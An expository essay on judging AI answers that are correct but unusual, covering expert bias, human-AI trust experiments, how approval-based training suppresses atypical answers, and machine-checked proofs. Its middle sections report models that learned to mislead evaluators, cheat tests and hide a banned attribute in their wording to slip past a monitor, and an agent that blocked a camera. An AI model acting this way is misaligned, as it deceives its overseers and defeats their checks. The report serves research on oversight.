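A reliable source should change an expert's mind, but an expert who begins with a low opinion of an answer can easily let that opinion distort how they read the evidence. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, explains that on the Bayesian view two people can start with different priors, see the same evidence and reach different conclusions without either being unreasonable. This is true only if both judge the strength of the evidence soundly.

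Suppose an expert gives an odd claim a 5% chance of being true, then reads evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:19 to 20:19, a probability of a little over 50%. Now suppose the expert thinks that evidence for such an odd claim must be weak and treats it as only four times as likely. The probability is then about 17%. The expert has counted the claim's oddness twice, because the 5% already reflected it.

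Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested whether scientists rate evidence as better when it agrees with what they already believe. In the first study, he gave advanced science graduate students weak or strong beliefs about two made-up issues, then showed them research reports of high or low quality. The students rated reports that agreed with their new beliefs as better research, and the effect was larger for strong beliefs.

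The second study used a real dispute, over extrasensory perception. Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, says Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and that 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. Each received a report of an invented telepathy experiment, in which a "sender" tried to pass information to a "receiver" elsewhere. The report described either good or poor methods, for example in randomising the material and keeping the two people apart, and either a positive or a negative result. Both groups gave higher ratings to reports whose results matched their existing beliefs.

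MacCoun writes that the effect was stronger among the sceptics, but Ersby notes that this difference was only marginally significant. It could also be explained by the sceptics holding stronger beliefs, as the first study suggests they did. Because response rates were so low, the people who replied may have been those who cared most about the dispute.

Sceptics are partly justified. A result that seems impossible is a sign that something may have gone wrong in the experiment. Robert Feldt, for example, found a fault in his simulator after aircraft-braking programs appeared nearly perfect. Someone who doubts telepathy can likewise reasonably suspect a hidden flaw in a positive report and look harder for it. But that suspicion comes from their prior belief that telepathy is unlikely, so if they then cite the suspected flaw as a further reason to disbelieve in telepathy, they count that prior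 twice.

Looking harder does find real mistakes. In an experiment that MacCoun describes, Mahoney (1977) sent specialists in behaviour modification versions of a manuscript about the effects of rewards, with identical methods but different results. The specialists rated the methods more highly when the results supported their views. The manuscript also contained an error that Mahoney had not intended, and reviewers who disliked the results were more likely to notice it. The sympathetic reviewers should have found it too. Similarly, reviewers may reject a flawed proof of an unexpected conclusion but accept an equally flawed proof of the expected one.

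Expertise doesn't seem to stop prior beliefs from affecting how people judge evidence. Doebel and Hassani (2023) report in a conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations of Hypothetical Research Findings*, that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced psychological scientists more than they influenced undergraduates. Yet only graduate students and faculty recognised when an experiment's results were weak.

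MacCoun reports that, in a 1985 study, Lord and colleagues eliminated the bias by asking people how they would have judged the same research if it had found the opposite. Asking them to be unbiased did not help. An expert reading an AI system's proof could ask of each step whether they would accept it in a proof of the result everyone expected.

### Two experiments with non-experts

A prior in favour of the machine can distort judgement too. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with people who knew that an AI model was usually but not always right. The participants had no relevant expertise, so the results are about how people use a model's record and arguments, not how specialists react to unusual answers.

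In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated how probable they thought each answer was, discussed the question with an OpenAI model, and then stated their probabilities again. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Before the discussion, half the participants also read an argument by the model for each answer.

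| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Participants before the discussion | 55% |
| Participants after the discussion | 71% |
| The model on its own | 75% |

The participants improved a great deal, but they would have done better still by always accepting the model's answer. The formula shows why doubt was expensive here. If a person's first guess is right 55% of the time, it disagrees with 45% of the model's correct answers and 55% of its wrong ones. With the model right 75% of the time, it is still right in about 71% of the disagreements. (This assumes that first guesses were equally accurate whether or not the model was right.)

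The discussions contained some useful information, since on average they multiplied the odds people gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although it made no clear difference overall. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

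They also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the correct answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 20, the model argued for the correct answer this time. In 40, people caught it in contradictions, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that catching contradictions would not work on a model whose wrong beliefs were consistent or that was skilled at deception.

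The second experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each on similar topics over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

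The guidance did not help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it, and specialists who reviewed it thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to be useful. After doing their research, the freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of those offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

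Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the explanation, although a wrong answer can contain many true statements. This is likely, but the experiment can't isolate the effect because it didn't randomly assign some people to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. The researchers did recruit ten people to work without AI, who also averaged 73%, so there is no sign that seeing the answer made people less accurate overall. Scores among those ten varied widely. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%.

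The two top scorers illustrate when it makes sense to override a system that is usually right. Someone who can reach 90% alone should often trust their own conclusion over that of a model that is right 75% of the time, while someone who can reach 55% almost never should. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments, which fits this pattern. When people were better than the AI system, the two together usually did better than either alone, but when the system was better, adding people usually made the results worse.

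In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this shows much skill at catching errors. When they reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model did worse, though this could be because harder questions led to longer conversations. People may simply have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. If that explains the advantage of working with the model, the advantage will shrink as models come to know everything their users know.

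### What each mistake costs

Even a well-founded probability doesn't settle what to do. Let *L* be the harm from accepting a wrong answer and *V* the loss from rejecting a correct one. Accepting is the better choice if the chance that the answer is correct is above

$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+V},$$

a threshold that MacCoun takes from decision theory. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p\** is 50%. When an expert has objected to the 95%-accurate system, the chance that it is right is 81%, so accepting its answer is better as long as a false acceptance is less than about 4.3 times as bad as a false rejection. At the ratio of about fifteen that Chen and colleagues estimated for their AI overseers, the threshold is 94%, and an expert should reject the answer despite thinking it probably correct.

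People who reject a correct answer usually lose time, such as a year spent on a worse design, or the benefit of something nobody builds. The loss may be only a delay if someone else later finds the same answer. Lackenby could have lost a sound proof strategy if he had thrown out a draft that the system itself had labelled incorrect. Accepting a wrong answer can do little harm, as with a bad opening in a practice game, or irreversible harm, as with a drug that injures patients.

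The consequences of being wrong can justify different decisions, but MacCoun stresses that they can't justify different readings of the evidence. If a regulator and a researcher both think an answer is 81% likely to be correct, the regulator might reasonably refuse to use it while the researcher goes ahead. The refusal is not a false rejection, because the regulator has not called the answer wrong.

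The harm from misjudging an AI system also builds up with daily use. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited time between doing each project carefully and doing more projects. A worker who overestimates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable system leads to worse results overall. A worker who underestimates it still benefits as the system improves, though more slowly. Excessive doubt is therefore the safer mistake in this model. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and Qi and Wang did not test it on real workers.

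Often the expert can check the answer instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Suppose accepting a wrong answer would waste 100 days of work and rejecting a correct one would waste 20. If the answer has an 81% chance of being correct, accepting it wastes 19 days on average and rejecting it wastes about 16, so rejecting is better. But a conclusive check is better than either if it takes less than 16 days. When the check takes a few minutes, as with the three points that refute the Jacobian conjecture, the expert should do it almost regardless of how likely they are to be mistaken.

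Checking the proposed gravitational-wave detectors conclusively would mean building one, but an expert can still look for a partial check, such as a second opinion. If another expert with the same error rates also objects, the chance that a 95%-accurate system is right falls from 81% to about 50%. This assumes that the two experts make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they had the same training or if the second already knows the first one's verdict.

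## What does training on human approval do to correct but unusual answers?

Training a model on people's ratings makes the answers raters like more common, whether or not they are correct. A correct but unusual answer becomes more common only if raters value its quality more than they dislike its strangeness. There is fair evidence that raters prefer typical text, and that training on approval can raise approval without raising correctness. Developers can avoid relying on raters' tastes by training on results instead, but a model may then learn to get high scores by cheating.

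### How ratings change a model

Developers usually collect ratings as paired comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then assume that each answer has a hidden score, *r*, and that the gap between two scores determines how often raters will pick one answer over the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

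If the scores are equal, raters pick each answer half the time. An answer wins 73% of comparisons if it is one point ahead and 88% if it is two points ahead.

A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict these scores. Developers adjust it until its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible, and it can then score answers no one has seen.

The developers next train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They also penalise it for moving far from its starting behaviour, and β is the weight of that penalty. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use a known formula for the best balance between the two aims:

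$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here π(*y*) is the share of the time the model gives answer *y*, and ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The smaller β is, the further the ratings can move the model from where it started.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a prompt, a familiar one 95% of the time and an unusual one 5% of the time. The unusual answer is 1 point better, but raters take off 1.5 points because it is unfamiliar. This leaves it half a point behind, so raters prefer it in 38% of comparisons. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is only a model of training.

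The reward model learns only from the raters' choices. An ordinary answer that was half a point worse would also win 38% of its comparisons, so the reward model can't distinguish an answer that lost because it was strange from one that lost because it was worse.

With β = 0.5, training multiplies the unusual answer's weight by *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37. Its weight falls from 0.05 to 0.018 while the familiar answer's stays at 0.95, so the unusual answer makes up about 2% of outputs. Without the penalty, raters would have preferred the unusual answer 73% of the time, and training would have multiplied its weight by *e*², or about 7.4, bringing it to 28% of outputs.

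| β | Share of the unusual answer after training, with the penalty | Share without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 99.9% |

More than a third of the raters' votes went to the better answer, but strong training on those votes makes the model give the worse answer almost every time.

The result depends mostly on whether the penalty is larger than the advantage in quality. With a penalty of 0.9 instead of 1.5, the unusual answer would rise from 5% to 6%. The penalty also suppresses unusual answers that are wrong, which helps if most unusual answers are wrong.

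How often the model gave the unusual answer before training also matters, even when the ratings are fair. If the answer began at 1 in 10,000, a one-point advantage at β = 0.5 would raise it only to about 7 in 10,000. Real training may raise it less, because a model learns from the answers it produces, and it would rarely produce this one. *PRISM* (2026) similarly argues that when models have already lost variety, repeated attempts produce the same kind of answer, so rarer but stronger answers are harder to find.

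### Do raters prefer typical text?

Zhang and colleagues call the preference for familiar text typicality bias. They expected to find it because psychologists have shown that people tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To measure typicality, they used a base model, which is a language model that has only learned to predict text, and took the probability that it would write a given answer. They then wrote the reward as

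$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y),$$

leaving aside random noise, where *r*ₜᵣᵤₑ is the answer's real merit and α is how much raters reward typicality. If training starts from the same base model, putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Any α above zero makes common answers more common, even if they are no better than rare ones. If two equally good answers start with shares of 95% and 5%, and α equals β, training squares both shares and rescales them to sum to 100%, so the rarer answer falls from 5% to about 0.3%.

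*Verbalized Sampling* tests this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer usually had the higher helpfulness rating. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

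The result is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they are biased. Two answers can be equally correct while one is muddled or wanders off the subject, and a base model would be unlikely to write a muddled answer. Part of α may therefore reflect real differences in quality. People also rated the answers' correctness. If they marked down strange answers there too, comparing only answers with equal correctness ratings would hide that part of the penalty.

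A base model also measures how predictable the words are, not how conventional the idea is. It might count a new proof as typical because it is written in plain textbook prose, or a standard proof as atypical because its style is odd. The measures of novelty in the peer-review studies have a similar weakness.

Developers may be able to train some of the bias out of the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models that had learned from their training data to score answers higher for superficial features. The researchers retrained the models with added comparisons in which the answer with the superficial feature lost. This reduced the average error in the models' preferences by a modest 6.9%. To do the same for novelty, developers would need pairs in which a correct unusual answer beats a familiar one, and somebody would have to know that the unusual answers were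 correct.

### Where models lose their variety

Models give less varied answers after developers finish training them, as typicality bias predicts. But this loss of variety has other possible causes, and some of it happens before people start comparing answers.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through 13 versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers published it at every stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think and Instruct versions learned in three stages, first by imitating example answers, then from paired comparisons without a separate reward model, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model based on a score for each answer. The RL-Zero versions skipped the first two stages.

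| Version | Change from imitating examples | Change from paired comparisons | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. The Think version lost most of its variety by imitating answers from two other AI models, before it learned from any comparisons, so typicality bias in human ratings can't have caused that loss directly. The 23-point drop in the Instruct version doesn't reflect human taste alone, because an AI judge supplied some of the comparisons.

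The stage of training at which variety is lost may differ between models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, which found that imitation preserved variety but training on preferences destroyed it. After preference training, all the answers to a given question had essentially the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test.

Another explanation for the loss, given in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), is that the training damages the step in which a model picks its next word at random. On that account, a model can still describe how likely each of many possible answers is, yet give the same answer every time. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists typicality bias as one of several proposed causes, and several of them may operate at once.

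Because losing wrong answers is harmless, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers only, on six tasks where they could check correctness. On mathematics problems, 57% to 64% of the loss in variety remained, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions and less than 10% on one programming test. Training therefore narrowed the range of correct answers on some tasks, though the figures don't show whether the answers that disappeared were unconventional.

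Their result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, is closer to the problem of unusual answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers usually improves accuracy, but on these questions it made every model less accurate than taking a single answer. This happened because the models kept converging on the misconception.

Models trained on human approval can often still produce the rarer answers. *Verbalized Sampling* asked models for several answers at once, with a probability for each, and got creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when it asked for one answer at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method did no better than asking for all the answers, and sometimes did worse. With either method, someone still has to work out which of the rarer answers are correct.

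### Training that raised approval but not correctness

Training on approval can also make wrong answers harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks and compared people's judgements before and after. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of approval-based training.)

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

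For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on ratings of arguments about similar questions and the other on a large public collection of chatbot comparisons. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

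| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar questions | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot comparisons | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently, invented more convincing evidence, and wrote incorrect programs that more often passed the evaluators' tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

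When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the approval signal, not the training method, caused the problem. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the size of the effect may not be the same for experts who have a week.

The experiment was not designed to test unusual answers, and its reading task offered only two answers, which left no room for an unconventional one. In the programming task, the trained models' wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, yet evaluators accepted them more often. Approval-based training therefore favours whatever passes the raters' checks, which here were mostly simple tests, and that isn't always what looks familiar.

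*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses using AI systems to do safety research, where many tasks have no clear test of success. It argues that a model trained on human approval will mostly stop making the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will be the ones they miss. It also warns that some correct solutions may rest on arguments that people can't follow. Raters have no sound basis for approving such arguments, so their ratings could suppress correct answers of this kind while letting polished wrong ones through.

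None of these experiments tracked correct but unconventional answers during training. To do so, researchers could take problems with known unusual solutions, have experts rate a model's attempts, train the model on the ratings, and count how often the unusual solutions appeared before and after. Training a second copy on whether its answers were actually correct would show how much of any decline came from the ratings. The 2% and 28% in the worked example are theoretical predictions for such a comparison, calculated from invented inputs.

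### Learning from results instead of ratings

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without human approval of its moves. Unlike AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, it started with random moves. In each position, a search looked ahead and chose a move. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which improved the next round of searches. Only the result of the game determined whether a move counted as good, so an unusual move that led to wins became more common.

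DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind had also redesigned the network, so the win alone does not show that human examples had held AlphaGo back. But DeepMind trained another network of the same new design to imitate human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did and still lost to AlphaGo Zero, so a reward for agreeing with experts would have favoured the weaker player.

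When a task takes several steps, such as solving a math problem, developers can grade each step or only the final result. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared the two on school-level word problems. Grading only results produced about as many correct final answers, but more of them rested on faulty reasoning. On harder competition problems, Lightman and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model trained on people's grades for each step was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers.

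These findings support grading steps when people can judge the steps reliably, which they might not be able to do for an unusual solution. A reviewer grading AlphaDev's sorting program line by line could easily mark down its shortcut, whereas a test of the whole program checks only whether every list comes out sorted. But grading steps can also give credit for good work in an incomplete answer, such as the clever strategy in Lackenby's draft proof.

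Results are a safe guide only if the score measures what the developers want. Winning at Go is what the developers want, but most scores are imperfect substitutes. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure, as when a program repaired by GenProg returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. More capable models do it too. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly. Those tasks are an extreme case, and the figure doesn't show what caused the cheating, but rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat.

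### MONA's compromise

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", for tasks in which an AI system acts in several steps. It is meant to let people keep control over strategies that they could not recognise as cheating.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. If an early action makes it easier to cheat later, the system learns to take it, even if no one action looks suspicious. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. Under MONA, the system learns from the reward for its current action alone:

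$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r^{I}+r^{A}.$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task without seeing what it leads to. The system can still learn long-term plans, but only from the overseer's foresight.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose a system must choose a first action, none of which has any immediate reward.

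| First step of | Reward that would follow | Real value | Overseer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar plan | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| An unusual, excellent plan | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| A reward hack | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning would teach the system to choose the hack, and MONA would teach it to choose the familiar plan, so neither would lead it to the best plan. If no hack were possible, as in Go, ordinary reinforcement learning would find the best plan and MONA would still miss it.

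### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which cheating was possible and compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a Google language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the difficult cases. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored poorly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better.

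In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, then used the tone to decide. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model's accuracy hardly changed, and was about as high as possible without using nationality.

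The third task was a simple simulation on a grid. An agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and the game ended as soon as a camera detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both blocks into the hole, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates very inaccurate, an agent that considered only its current action could fail at the task, but one allowed to plan a few steps ahead could succeed without cheating.

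These results support the claim that MONA prevents multi-step reward hacking, at least in small tasks that researchers designed for it. They provide little evidence about MONA's drawbacks, because the unusual strategies in these tasks were always dishonest, and no task contained an excellent plan that the overseer would have undervalued.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to achieve with MONA, because people did not foresee its value. They recommended MONA for future systems whose cheating people might not notice, not for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating people could usually catch.

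MONA still rewards an unusual answer that succeeds immediately, such as a complete program that passes thorough tests. It may suppress unusual answers if their benefits come later and the overseer can't foresee them. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as when a program simply stores the expected test outputs or a chatbot tells users what they want to hear.

How much is lost depends on how overseers decide what to approve. In the strictest version, they approve an action only if they could finish the task from there themselves. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers can often use a looser standard and approve actions that would help the AI system finish the task. The system could also explain its action first, though this gives it more opportunity to mislead. For important decisions, developers could consult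 a prediction market or pay a research team to study the plan. Each of these could lead to approval for unusual plans that a single overseer would have rejected.

Outcomes have vindicated unusual answers elsewhere, but letting the overseer see how a plan turned out can also lead a model to hide information in its answers. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this on the loan task, letting a fixed copy of the decision-making model finish the task and using its score as the approval for the rewritten application. The model went back to hiding nationality in the application's tone, because the copy picked up the signal and scored well.

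They also suggest a setting between the two methods, in which a system learns from the rewards of its next few actions and relies on the overseer's approval for anything later. Unusual actions that led to rewards within those few steps could then survive training. In the grid task, planning further ahead usually improved performance, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

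## Can tests, proofs and experiments replace expert judgement?

Rewarding an AI system for results can preserve correct answers that human raters would have marked down. Similarly, people can test a single answer instead of asking an expert whether it looks right. In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read in full, because computers had checked every step. Experts still had to make sure that the computers had checked the right statement. Most fields have no test this decisive, and in some the result comes too late to help.

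### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for any number *x* above a few thousand is less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi},$$

which is about 550 for a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the primes to the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

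On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, posted a four-page note claiming a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times reported that he had published only Lean code, with no readable version, and that he credited Claude with the crucial steps, writing that near the end it "far outpaced me". *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines with no comments.

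The method descends from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about number systems with finitely many elements. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero *M* times at each solution, there are at most *D*/*M* solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. According to Maier, Alpöge's note credits Claude with the decisive substitute for derivatives, a very long chain of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another.

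News reports also mentioned a written version of 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported that Alpöge later called the figure a joke and apologised. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still repeated the figure in December.

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and Maier notes that almost all are wrong. A specialist would normally be right to ignore a proof whose author admits he hasn't mastered it. But a reliable check can make even such a proof credible. Suppose, for illustration, that one claimed proof in 1,000 is correct, and that the check passes every correct proof but only one wrong proof in a million. Passing it would change the odds from 999 to 1 against the proof to about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. The one-in-a-million rate depends on how well people carry out the check.

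### Four criteria for trusting a Lean proof

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out four questions to ask about any such claim, so nobody could have chosen them to suit this proof. The post appeared on Xena, the blog of Kevin Buzzard's project to write mathematics in Lean. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four criteria. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, which human experts review.

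The formal statement must mean the same thing as the theorem. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not equal to *c*ⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still compile it but would accept no proof of it.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because Mathlib already contained a short statement that experts had vetted. In ordinary notation it is

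$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq -2(n+1)\ \text{for every natural number } n,\quad s\neq 1\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

Since *n* can be 0, the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros that Riemann set aside. The third excludes the one point where the zeta function has no finite value.

Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement alone relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because a mistake in a definition would probably make the statement false and therefore unprovable. But a mistake could also make the statement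 too easy to prove, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

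The code must also compile, meaning that Lean must process all of it without errors, which can take a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he refused to make any claim about the proof until he had compiled it on a machine with 96 processor cores. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code.

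The compiled code must then prove exactly the intended statement. A file could define its own "zeta function" and prove something about that instead. To rule this out, the communities wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and used only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that this statement was the same as the theorem Alpöge had proved.

Finally, the proof must not exploit a flaw in Lean itself. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed rules of logic, has had at least one bug that could have let through a false proof. Volunteers therefore ran several kernels written by different programmers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the kernels also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary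 set theory is sound. These checks protect against error much better than agreement between AlphaGo and KataGo, which learned to play in similar ways and could share a weakness.

### The work left for experts

Sutherland (2026) published the result of each check in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the announcement. One independent kernel accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. By contrast, twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and ended up "99%" sure, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then had a computer check the proof, which took until 2014 and, according to the Indian Express, about 20 person-years of work.

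Some of Sutherland's results needed an expert to interpret them. Two older checking programs couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions. Another reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Someone who counted only passes and failures could have reported that several checkers had failed to accept the proof, which would have been true but misleading.

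The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier wrote that its run on the complete export had not finished by the morning of 22 November. By then the kernel had accepted every file separately, and Buzzard was still waiting for the full comparison run.

Sutherland and Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*), who is at the University of Waterloo, both ran their checks with Claude Code, an AI programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. This would be a serious weakness if the tool had determined whether the proof was valid, but the kernels did that, and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the runs.

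People also had to work out how much the code proved. It covers the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It doesn't cover the broader families of functions to which mathematicians often extend the hypothesis.

### Shorter versions and the Clay Institute

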